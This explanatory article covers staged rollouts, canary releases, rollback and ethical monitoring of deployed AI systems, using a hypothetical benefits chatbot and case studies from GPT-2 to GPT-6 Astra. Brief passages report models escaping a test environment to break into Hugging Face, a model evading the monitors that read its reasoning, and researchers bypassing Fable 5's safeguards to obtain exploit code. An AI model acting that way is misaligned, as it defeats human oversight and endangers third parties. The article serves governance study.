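# Staged rollouts and post-deployment maintenance of AI systems: measuring ethical metrics after launch

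## What happens to an AI system between its first users and its retirement?

In a staged rollout, a developer releases an AI system to a few people, measures what happens, and lets more people in if the results are good enough. After launch, the developer keeps measuring, and corrects, pauses or withdraws the system when the measurements or complaints call for it. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They argue for monitoring AI systems because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A clean test result before launch is therefore weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave in use than it would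 be for a payroll program.

### The model and the system around it

Suppose a regional agency builds a chatbot that advises residents on public benefits, including who qualifies for housing support, which documents a disability claim needs and when a childcare payment stops. The chatbot uses a language model that the agency licenses from a developer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) plus their architecture (the computational plan for using them). It defines a system as one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other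 software.

The agency never changes the model's parameters, but it builds and edits everything around them. It writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. This prompt limits the chatbot to benefits and requires it to refer people in danger to a human adviser. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, describes them as the main control that product teams have. Filters check the chatbot's input and output, and block replies that contain, for example, someone else's bank details. Retrieval software finds passages in the agency's rulebook and places them beside the user's question, so the model can draw on current rules as well as its training. Tools let the chatbot act outside the conversation, for example to calculate a payment or book an appointment. The product's memory stores notes outside the model and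 adds details from them to later conversations, so a resident doesn't have to describe her household twice. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives a similar description of deployed products in general, in which the model's weights stay fixed and the software around it assembles the text that the model works on.

A change to any of these parts can change the answers. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, puts this in notation. Write the system's configuration as

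c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e),

where k is the code, d the data, f the rules that turn raw data into inputs, θ the model, p the prompt and the logic that links the steps, and e the computing environment. The behaviour that users see is B(c), a function of the whole list. An edit to p alone can therefore alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch. If someone at the agency adds "keep answers short" to the system prompt, the exceptions may drop out of the answers on eligibility, and the exceptions are what many residents came for.

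The clearest experimental evidence comes from studies of retrieval. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make them less safe, even when both the model and the documents were safe on their own. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Saravanan, 2026) separated the possible causes by testing harmful requests under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with random safe documents. Whether harmless documents weakened the safeguards depended on the model, but good behaviour without retrieval did not guarantee good behaviour with it. The agency therefore has to test the chatbot as residents will use it, rather than rely on the developer's safety tests of the model without retrieval.

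Residents see none of this. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views of system prompts, notes that several parties can change a prompt at any time without users knowing, and that users may mistake the effects of a prompt for traits of the model. A complaint that "the AI has got worse" seldom identifies the part at fault, and the agency is unlikely to find it without a dated record of every change.

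### From the first caseworker to the last resident

The chatbot can reach the public through access stages or traffic stages. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), which requires Australian government agencies to phase their rollouts, mentions both. Each access stage lets more people use the system, starting with staff, then invited testers, then some of the public, then everyone. Each traffic stage raises the share of requests that a new version serves while the old version handles the rest. Access stages suit a new product, and traffic stages become more useful once there is an earlier version to compare with.

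The agency's caseworkers are the chatbot's first users. They ask it questions from their daily work and check the replies against what they know. The risk falls on them and, indirectly, on the claimants whose files they handle. Caseworkers are good at spotting a wrong rule or a missing page in the rulebook, but they are poor stand-ins for the public because they use official vocabulary and already know part of the answer.

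This stage can count as deployment even though no resident has seen the product. Rao and colleagues start the post-deployment period when a system enters at least partial working operation, and they count any type of measurement as monitoring. Post-deployment monitoring of the chatbot therefore begins when the first caseworker uses it on a live claim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that many writers also use "monitoring" for tests before launch.

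Outside testers try the chatbot next. They might include welfare advisers, a disability organisation and some people who have claimed benefits themselves. They know they are testing, and the agency asks them to confirm any answer with a person before acting on it, so the danger to them is small, although a tester who is waiting for a decision of her own may act on the answer anyway. The team learns how the chatbot copes with plain speech, several languages, screen readers and deliberate attempts to extract other people's data. It learns less about what people in need will ask, because someone trying out a product asks different questions from someone whose rent is due on Friday.

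Then the agency opens the chatbot to a small share of the visitors to its website. These people did not volunteer, and they will act on what they read. A man who reads that he does not qualify may never apply. The team gets its first real questions and can compare these visitors with those who still see only the old help pages. For later versions, this step is usually a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the new version. Sometimes a shadow run comes first, in which the new version processes real requests but nobody sees its answers. A rare harm may not turn up at this stage.

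General release opens the system to everyone, including people in crisis and people whose relatives type for them. For the first time, the team has enough conversations to see rare failures and differences between groups, and enough time to see slow effects, such as whether residents who asked about a payment went on to receive it. The team should also check whether certain demographic groups are not using the system, as the Australian standard suggests. Conversation logs alone are not enough for this, because they contain no record of people who stay away.

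Several organizations each hold part of the evidence at this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis, and lists three sources for it: data on where a model is deployed and how much it is used there, data on how people use a particular application, and reports of impacts and incidents. For the benefits chatbot, the model's developer holds much of the deployment data, and the agency holds most of the data on how people use the application. Appeal tribunals and advice charities hold a good part of the impact and incident reports, but have no access to the conversations.

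Updates continue for as long as the system is in use. The developer replaces the model, the agency rewrites the prompt, or the legislature changes the rules. Each change creates a new configuration, which should go through a shorter version of the same stages. Because an agency may not control when the model is updated, the Australian standard says agencies should understand how automatic updates would affect the system in production and whether they can be switched off. Even an unchanged chatbot will start giving wrong answers on the day new payment rates take effect. Engineers use the term drift for changes in the inputs, the users or the correct answers that make earlier test results unreliable. Alenezi concludes that such systems are permanently in maintenance, whereas older accounts of software treated maintenance as the last phase.

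Retirement is the final stage of the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, after discovery and operation. It carries its own risks, because some residents will depend on the chatbot and some will have let it store details of their households. The Australian standard requires an agency to analyse the impact of the shutdown, tell users the schedule and the reasons, point them to alternatives, and preserve the compliance records while it wipes or repurposes the machines. Residents as well as auditors may need these records, because someone may contest a lost payment long after the chatbot that gave the advice has been shut down. The standard also suggests reviewing the system's whole life so that the team can learn from it.

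### What stops an expansion, and what reverses one

At every step, somebody has to decide whether the system may go further. The team needs ethical metrics to make that decision, which measure whether a system harms, deceives or unfairly treats people, as distinct from its speed, cost or popularity. For the benefits chatbot, one such metric would be the share of eligibility answers that wrongly discourage a person who qualifies. Another would be the gap in that share between residents who write in the majority language and residents who do not. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) similarly separates technical from ethical performance, and classes effects on fairness, safety and accountability as ethical.

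Some metrics the team only watches. A blocking metric is one whose failure stops the launch or the expansion. Alenezi's formal version shows how strict that is. The team fixes a set of test cases D, a list of metrics m₁, m₂ and so on, and a limit τ for each. A configuration c is acceptable only if

mⱼ(B(c), D) is within τⱼ for every j.

Because a version must pass on every metric, a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. A chatbot that is fast and popular but exceeds its limit on wrongful discouragement stays at its current stage. The test uses a finite sample, so an unacceptable version may pass by chance. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if the probability of accepting such a version is at most δ.

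The formula does not settle which metrics should block a rollout or where the limits should lie, and those are judgements about people. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, advise setting the thresholds before each stage begins. They treat these thresholds as provisional and give the most weight to evidence from late stages and real use. Their framework is based on interviews, surveys and workshops with companies and public bodies, so it records experienced opinion and does not test whether such thresholds prevent harm.

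Suppose that a week after an update, the chatbot starts wrongly telling users that people in temporary accommodation cannot claim housing support. The agency can roll back, returning users to the earlier version. Rollback is quick, and the team knows how the earlier version behaved. The Australian standard recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and leaves other failures to human judgement. Alenezi argues for restoring the whole configuration, since a model may depend on the particular data and indexes that went with it. But if the same update added this year's payment rates, a full rollback would also restore last year's rates.

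The agency can instead fix forward, which means leaving the new version live and correcting it with a new prompt, a filter or another model update. This keeps the new rates, but the corrected version is untested, and the repair may break something else. Neither course helps the residents who have already read the wrong answer and given up, so the agency has to find them and write to them.

### Why ordinary software alarms miss these failures

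Most online services already have alarms. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, recommends tracking four signals: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to their limits). Tracking all four will catch most outages.

For example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she can claim housing support while she sleeps at her sister's flat. The retrieval software finds an outdated passage, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that she cannot. The reply arrives in the usual time, the server returns the code for a successful request, and nothing is overloaded. Her conversation looks the same on all four signals as one with a correct answer, because the signals only measure whether the software delivered an answer.

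Google's engineers count a "success" response with the wrong content as an error, and their chapter says that only an end-to-end test of the whole system can detect it. Someone can write that test for an ordinary web page because the right content is known, but a chatbot accepts any question in any wording, and nobody has the right answer to most of what people will ask. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and industry writing, uses the term "silent failures" for cases where a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its fairness or safety gets worse.

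Some of the usual metrics may even improve. A resident who is confidently told "no" doesn't ask follow-up questions, so conversations get shorter and the service gets cheaper to run. A manager who sees only the operational dashboard could mistake the effects of the housing error for progress.

Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which covers infrastructure, from five other kinds: functionality, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The wrong housing answer falls under several of those five but not under operational monitoring. Yet Jönsson and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that most monitoring still focuses on technical measures such as latency, accuracy and drift, with less attention to fairness and privacy. To catch the housing error, the agency would have to check a sample of conversations against the rules in force and find out what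 the residents did next.

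## Why release in stages instead of to everyone at once?

If the benefits agency released its chatbot to every resident on the first day, people who need an answer that day would get one. A staged release makes them wait through the weeks when only caseworkers and testers can use it. Developers who accept this delay give five main reasons for it, each of which depends on conditions that don't always hold.

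The most familiar reason to release in stages is that testing has limits. Rao and colleagues argue that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. If they are right, a team has to let some people use the system before it can learn how the system treats them. Staged release works only if the early users resemble the later ones. Caseworkers do not. It also requires somebody with time to study the results.

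A small first group also limits the damage. Suppose the chatbot wrongly discourages one visitor in a thousand and the team takes a week to notice. If 2,000 people use it that week, about two lose money they were owed, compared with about 400 if 400,000 people use it. This calculation assumes that harm falls on users and grows with their number, which is reasonable for bad benefits advice but not for a model that can break into computers, because one malicious user could shut down a hospital and harm patients who never used the product.

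For models that can find flaws in software, developers argue that defenders should get access first, so that they can fix their software before attackers have an equally good tool. This assumes that defenders can make repairs faster than rivals can build a comparable model, and that nobody with early access leaks or abuses the original.

The other two reasons come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and concern "iterative deployment", which differs from a staged rollout because it runs across successive models. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* presents it as a way to make the next system safe by learning from the current one. A passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that it gives society time to adapt. For that to happen, people outside the company must notice each step and act before the next one. Learning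 from the current system also requires the next one to resemble it. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's models change so little.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

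OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared malicious uses such as fake news. The language model could write several coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), a progress report from August, lists the first three releases as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November with its code and weights. Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners studied how people might misuse the model.

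In August, OpenAI also wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest model. It gave no threshold, so this commitment was much looser than the blocking metrics that Alenezi describes.

Synced (2019), an AI news site, listed what OpenAI had observed about GPT-2 after nine months. People found the model's writing convincing, others could retrain it for misuse, and machine-written text was hard to detect. OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse by then, and it thought the field needed standards for studying bias.

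The finding on misuse is weak evidence of safety. Anyone could download the smaller versions and run them in private, so OpenAI had no conversations to sample and had to look for signs of misuse elsewhere. OpenAI reported finding some discussion of GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Other groups had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". The last stage therefore served more to practice the process than to prevent harm. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI work, and that someone had to create them where none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial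 Intelligence, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, later described six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A fully closed system stays inside the company. Under gradual or staged access, the developer widens availability over time. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's own interface, and cloud or API access lets them build software on it. Downloadable access gives them the model itself, and fully open access adds the remaining components, such as training data and code. Solaiman argues that more closed systems concentrate power in the developer, while more open ones let many more people examine the model but leave the developer fewer ways to control misuse.

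### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used several of these levels for a single family of models, starting with its own staff. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company was worried that the model might damage its internal infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use. Staff got access on 24 February.

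On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to outside organisations for defensive security work and announced that it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic restricted access because it judged the model better than all but the most expert humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The system card states that the company's published safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic's managers made the decision, so no blocking metric in that policy would have stopped a general release.

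About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined Project Glasswing on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced this, said that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general access. One week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and called the new safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted how quickly the company had gone from a handful of organisations to the public, in under three months. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards throughout that time, but the two June announcements are hard to reconcile.

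Anthropic held back certain subjects when it released Fable 5 in June. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity, or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. The same happens when someone seems to be harvesting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that it had set the classifiers broadly so that it could release the model sooner, and that they also catch some harmless requests. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

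Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everybody. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow bypass is no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It restored access on 1 July.

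The restricted stage was unlikely to expose this bypass. Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for the very work that Fable 5's classifiers block, so their two months of use revealed little about the classifiers, though it revealed a lot about the model. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by introducing new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and refining them there. Anthropic and outside testers also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the public did not use this model and these classifiers together until the general release.

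### GPT-6 Astra's long pause and short first stage

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra before anyone outside the company could use it. The company concluded on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking skill in the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

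OpenAI had already halted some training for a separate reason. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the training phase that rewards a model for good results) on the newest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also reported that monitoring, one of the added precautions, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

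By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and restarted the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would get Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at launch, and that a vetted programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, would follow.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside software developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that this order was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities first. Subscribers on the most expensive plan were furious that corporate security customers had got access before them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on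 4 September for a messy launch, and the company offered an extra usage allowance for each day of waiting. By the next day Astra was open to all the main paid plans, according to *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Two days is too short to repair much software or learn much from the first customers. If Astra's staging protected anyone, it did so through the weeks of delay before launch and the limits on cybersecurity work that stayed in place afterwards. Astra also launched with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that under adversarial testing the model could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

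### Releases that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived because the model runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. Every request passes through those computers, so the company can refuse a request, add a classifier or switch the model off. It also keeps records it can use to learn what went wrong.

After an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or how. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the developer's knowledge, copy it and pass it on. If the developer deletes the original, the copies still work. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and people with bad intentions have no reason to. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, much as OpenAI's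 partners found that others could adapt GPT-2 for misuse. A developer can move a hosted model back towards the closed end of Solaiman's scale, but not a downloadable one.

Staging can still help before a model's weights are published. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. It can share the weights privately with researchers under contract. It can also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did, to learn about the larger ones, though each release is permanent. The time between releases can also help people who build defences. OpenAI found that software for detecting GPT-2's writing became more accurate when trained on the output of larger versions, and gave this as a reason for publishing the largest. None of these measures works if the dangerous ability appears only in the largest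 model, or only after someone retrains it.

### Four disputes over staging

In 2025 OpenAI and one of its former employees disagreed about the lessons of GPT-2's release. In its statement on safety, the company described its approach in 2019 as "outsized caution", left over from a time when it expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks) to arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that the approach was not based on that expectation. Nolan reported his account that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, as iterative deployment recommends. OpenAI's posts from 2019 support his description of the release.

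Brundage's larger worry was that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, a company may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything. The 2019 record can't settle whether the caution was excessive, because OpenAI could see so little of how people used the model. The 2026 record is more informative. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, weeks before it confirmed one, which is the opposite of what Brundage feared. OpenAI had also allowed for such a change earlier, when it wrote in its plans for AGI that it would significantly alter continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

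Another complaint concerns consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could do it. Drug makers do test products on people in stages, but their participants agree to take part and an outside committee reviews the trial. The usual reply, that releasing to everyone at once exposes more people with less known about the risks, is true but doesn't address consent. The benefits agency's outside testers volunteered, but the visitors to its website did not. Telling visitors that the system is new and giving them an easy route to a human adviser would bring the agency closer to consent, but would not fully achieve it.

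Staging also gives some people an advantage over others. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) described Mythos Preview's first recipients as a handful of major technology firms. Anthropic justifies the choice by the partners' reach. It estimated that, for most of those that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and in October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. I find the argument from reach convincing for the first weeks and much less so later. By Anthropic's own estimate, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, and about 200 organisations had them in early June. The people left out include defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful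 cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work.

Competition shortens the stages. A head start for defenders lasts only until a rival releases a similar model without restrictions, and in June Anthropic expected many companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months. Competition also puts pressure on developers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that Anthropic had softened an earlier pledge to pause development when it discovered certain capabilities. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. The Astra launch suggests that customers also press for faster releases, since the people who complained loudest were paying for early access. Yet OpenAI accepted weeks of delay despite the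 competition, so developers can resist this pressure even though it is strong.

### Has staging prevented any harm?

To show that staged release worked, we would need to know what would have happened under an immediate general release, and none of these cases offers that comparison. The absence of known GPT-2 misuse is equally consistent with the staging having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

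Project Glasswing has better evidence, because its partners repaired real flaws. In April, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 fixes for flaws it found with Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a marketing page. An attacker with the same model could have found some of those flaws in the same weeks, though it is unknown whether any attacker would have used them against Firefox's users. Repairs elsewhere were slower. By 22 May, 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to software maintainers had been patched, or about 6%, according to WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog and a weak source. If that is right, most of the known flaws were still open less than three weeks before Fable 5 reached the public, and the classifiers had to guard against attacks on flaws that had not been fixed during the head start.

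No public rollout plan could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the models responsible were still in testing. Internal use therefore needs its own stages, and it also provides the most direct evidence for staging. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave a model built for long tasks to a limited number of staff, who ran into failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole task sequences, and then restored access for a limited group. This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't estimate how much damage a wider release would have done. But only a few employees had the model when the failures came to light, and OpenAI changed it before letting them use it again.

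## How does a gradual rollout work, and how large must each stage be?

Suppose the benefits agency wants to replace the model behind its chatbot, which now handles 400,000 conversations a week. The new model did well in tests, and the agency has rewritten the system prompt to suit it. A gradual rollout adds several more checks before the new model reaches every resident. These checks are good at catching common or sudden failures. Detecting rare harms takes far more conversations than most rollout schedules allow, and some harms can't be detected with any number of conversations.

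### Before residents see the new version

The agency can begin with a shadow run, in which the new version receives a copy of each incoming question but residents still get the old version's answers. Reviewers then compare the two. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses, because a clinic can check a model on real work without putting patients at risk. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested the method on software for embodied agents, such as robots. The shadow stage exposed an average of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 departures from policy per run that isolated tests had missed.

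Shadow runs work less well for conversations. A resident's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so the agency can't learn how the resident would have reacted to the new version's answer. Replaying stored conversations through a new model has the same limit. The agency also has to disconnect the new version's tools, or every shadowed request for an appointment would produce a second booking. Google's *Canarying Releases*, another chapter of its engineers' handbook, warns that the two versions can interfere with each other if they share a cache, a store of recent results.

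The next stage is a release to staff. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and build software, has a *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* for changing the model behind a feature that suggests code. The guide puts the new model behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for chosen users. The team that builds the feature can try the model first, since its members know the current models well enough to judge speed and correctness. All GitLab staff must then have it before customers do. Their larger volume of requests shows whether GitLab needs a bigger quota for the model or extra software to tidy its suggestions. GitLab can exempt customers who are unable to switch in time. Everyone else gets the model, preferably through a release to a rising percentage of users, though the guide also allows a release to all users at once.

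GitLab's staff resemble many of its customers, which makes them better testers than the agency's caseworkers, but staff can still miss a serious fault. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code, its programming assistant. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

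### Choosing who gets the new version

At the canary stage, some residents get real answers from the new version, and the agency should choose them at random. It can use a hash function, which turns each user's ID into a number that looks random but never changes for that user. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, the agency can reach about 5% of users by giving the new version to everyone whose number is below 5. To expand to 20%, it raises the cutoff to 20, and the first group keeps the new version. If the agency adds a different label to the IDs for each release before hashing them, the same 5% won't test every update.

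The agency assigns users rather than single messages to a version because otherwise a resident could get conflicting answers about whether she qualifies. Assigning single messages would also make the comparison less reliable. As Google points out, an answer from the canary can change the user's next request, which may then go to the old version.

Keeping each person on one version concentrates the harm on fewer people. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than the overall rate suggested. The agency should therefore count harmed residents as well as harmed conversations.

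A gradual rollout also needs a control group that uses the old version at the same time. A comparison with last week would mix the effect of the new model with everything else that changed, such as a public holiday or a rent rise. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for an open-source release tool, is stricter: it recommends launching a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary (the new version on trial), giving both the same amount of traffic, and comparing the canary with that copy rather than with the main system.

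Equal-sized groups matter most when the canary is growing. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users on successive days, with a control group of matching size on each of the first four. Matching the sizes avoids Simpson's paradox, in which pooled figures mislead because the groups contain different mixes of cases. Suppose both versions give bad answers to 1% of questions on Wednesday and 3% on Saturday, when the questions are harder. If the new version serves 1% of traffic on Wednesday and 50% on Saturday, and the old version serves the rest, the pooled error rates are about 3.0% for the new version and 1.7% for the old, even though the two perform identically on each day.

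Before reading the results, the agency should check that each group has the size it intended. A discrepancy, called a sample ratio mismatch, usually invalidates the comparison, according to *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), an account of rollouts at Microsoft. For example, if the new version crashes before it saves its longest conversations, the worst conversations may be missing from its records. The agency must also keep separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a canary that fails 20% of its requests but serves only 5% of traffic adds just 1 percentage point to the overall error rate, which is easy to overlook.

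Even with random assignment, if conditions change during a comparison, such as when new payment rates take effect halfway through, the result averages two different situations. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that a model updated in response to drift may have learned from corrupted data.

### Gates, expansion and automatic reversal

A gate is a decision point between two stages, with conditions that the team wrote down beforehand. Xia and colleagues run a randomised comparison inside every stage and tighten the conditions as the groups grow:

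| Stage at Microsoft | Users | Length | Relative change the stage is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | About 10% |
| Regular users on the staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 1–3% |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% or less |

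Running a small stage for longer helps only a little, because the same people keep coming back. Among the earliest testers of Office 365, one week was enough to detect a 10% change in a crash metric. A second week would have added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8%.

The later stages can also work as an A/B test, which measures whether the new version does its job better, whereas a canary is mainly for detecting whether it has broken something. For example, when Microsoft's Word team gave Android users a new default view, most of the people who sent feedback loved it. But engagement rose only among users who created or edited documents, about 30% of the total, and fell among those who just read them. The team redesigned the feature. The benefits agency could similarly test whether more eligible residents complete a claim with the new version.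 However, an A/B test can mislead if its metrics are poorly chosen. In 2025, one gave favourable results for an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew.

*Statement 35* of the Australian standard requires government agencies to use phased rollouts, test the whole system, including code, model and data, and record why they made the change. It sets no stage sizes. *Statement 36* covers the tools for a rollout, such as automatic health checks before a new version receives traffic and software that shifts traffic between versions. It also covers rollback, but only as something agencies "should" have, even though phased rollouts are compulsory.

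To reverse a rollout automatically, the agency keeps the old version running and has its traffic-routing software send everyone back to it when a metric crosses a limit. Microsoft's system can shut down a rollout this way after a dramatic fall in a key metric. Spinnaker lets a team make a metric blocking by marking it as critical, so that failing it fails the whole canary whatever the other scores are. Software can act only on what it can measure quickly, and wrongly discouraging a resident triggers no error. A person has to decide when to reverse the rollout for such harms, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires every canary to have an explicit stop condition and somebody with the authority to stop it.

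Canary releases seem to prevent ordinary failures. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimates they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers incidents in a conventional app rather than bad advice from a chatbot.

### What has to go back together

Alenezi argues for restoring the whole configuration, not just the model, and the retrieval index is the clearest example. An embedding model converts each passage of the agency's rulebook into a list of numbers. The software does the same to a resident's question and looks for passages with similar numbers. If the agency restores the old embedding model but keeps the index that the new one built, the two sets of numbers are no longer comparable. The search still returns passages and reports no error, but the passages may be irrelevant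 to the question. Alenezi therefore wants the records for each live version to list everything it depends on.

Prompts belong on that list. In April 2026 Anthropic released a new Claude model, Opus 4.7, and at the same time told Claude Code to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release. Going back to the old model would not have fixed this drop, because the prompt affected both models.

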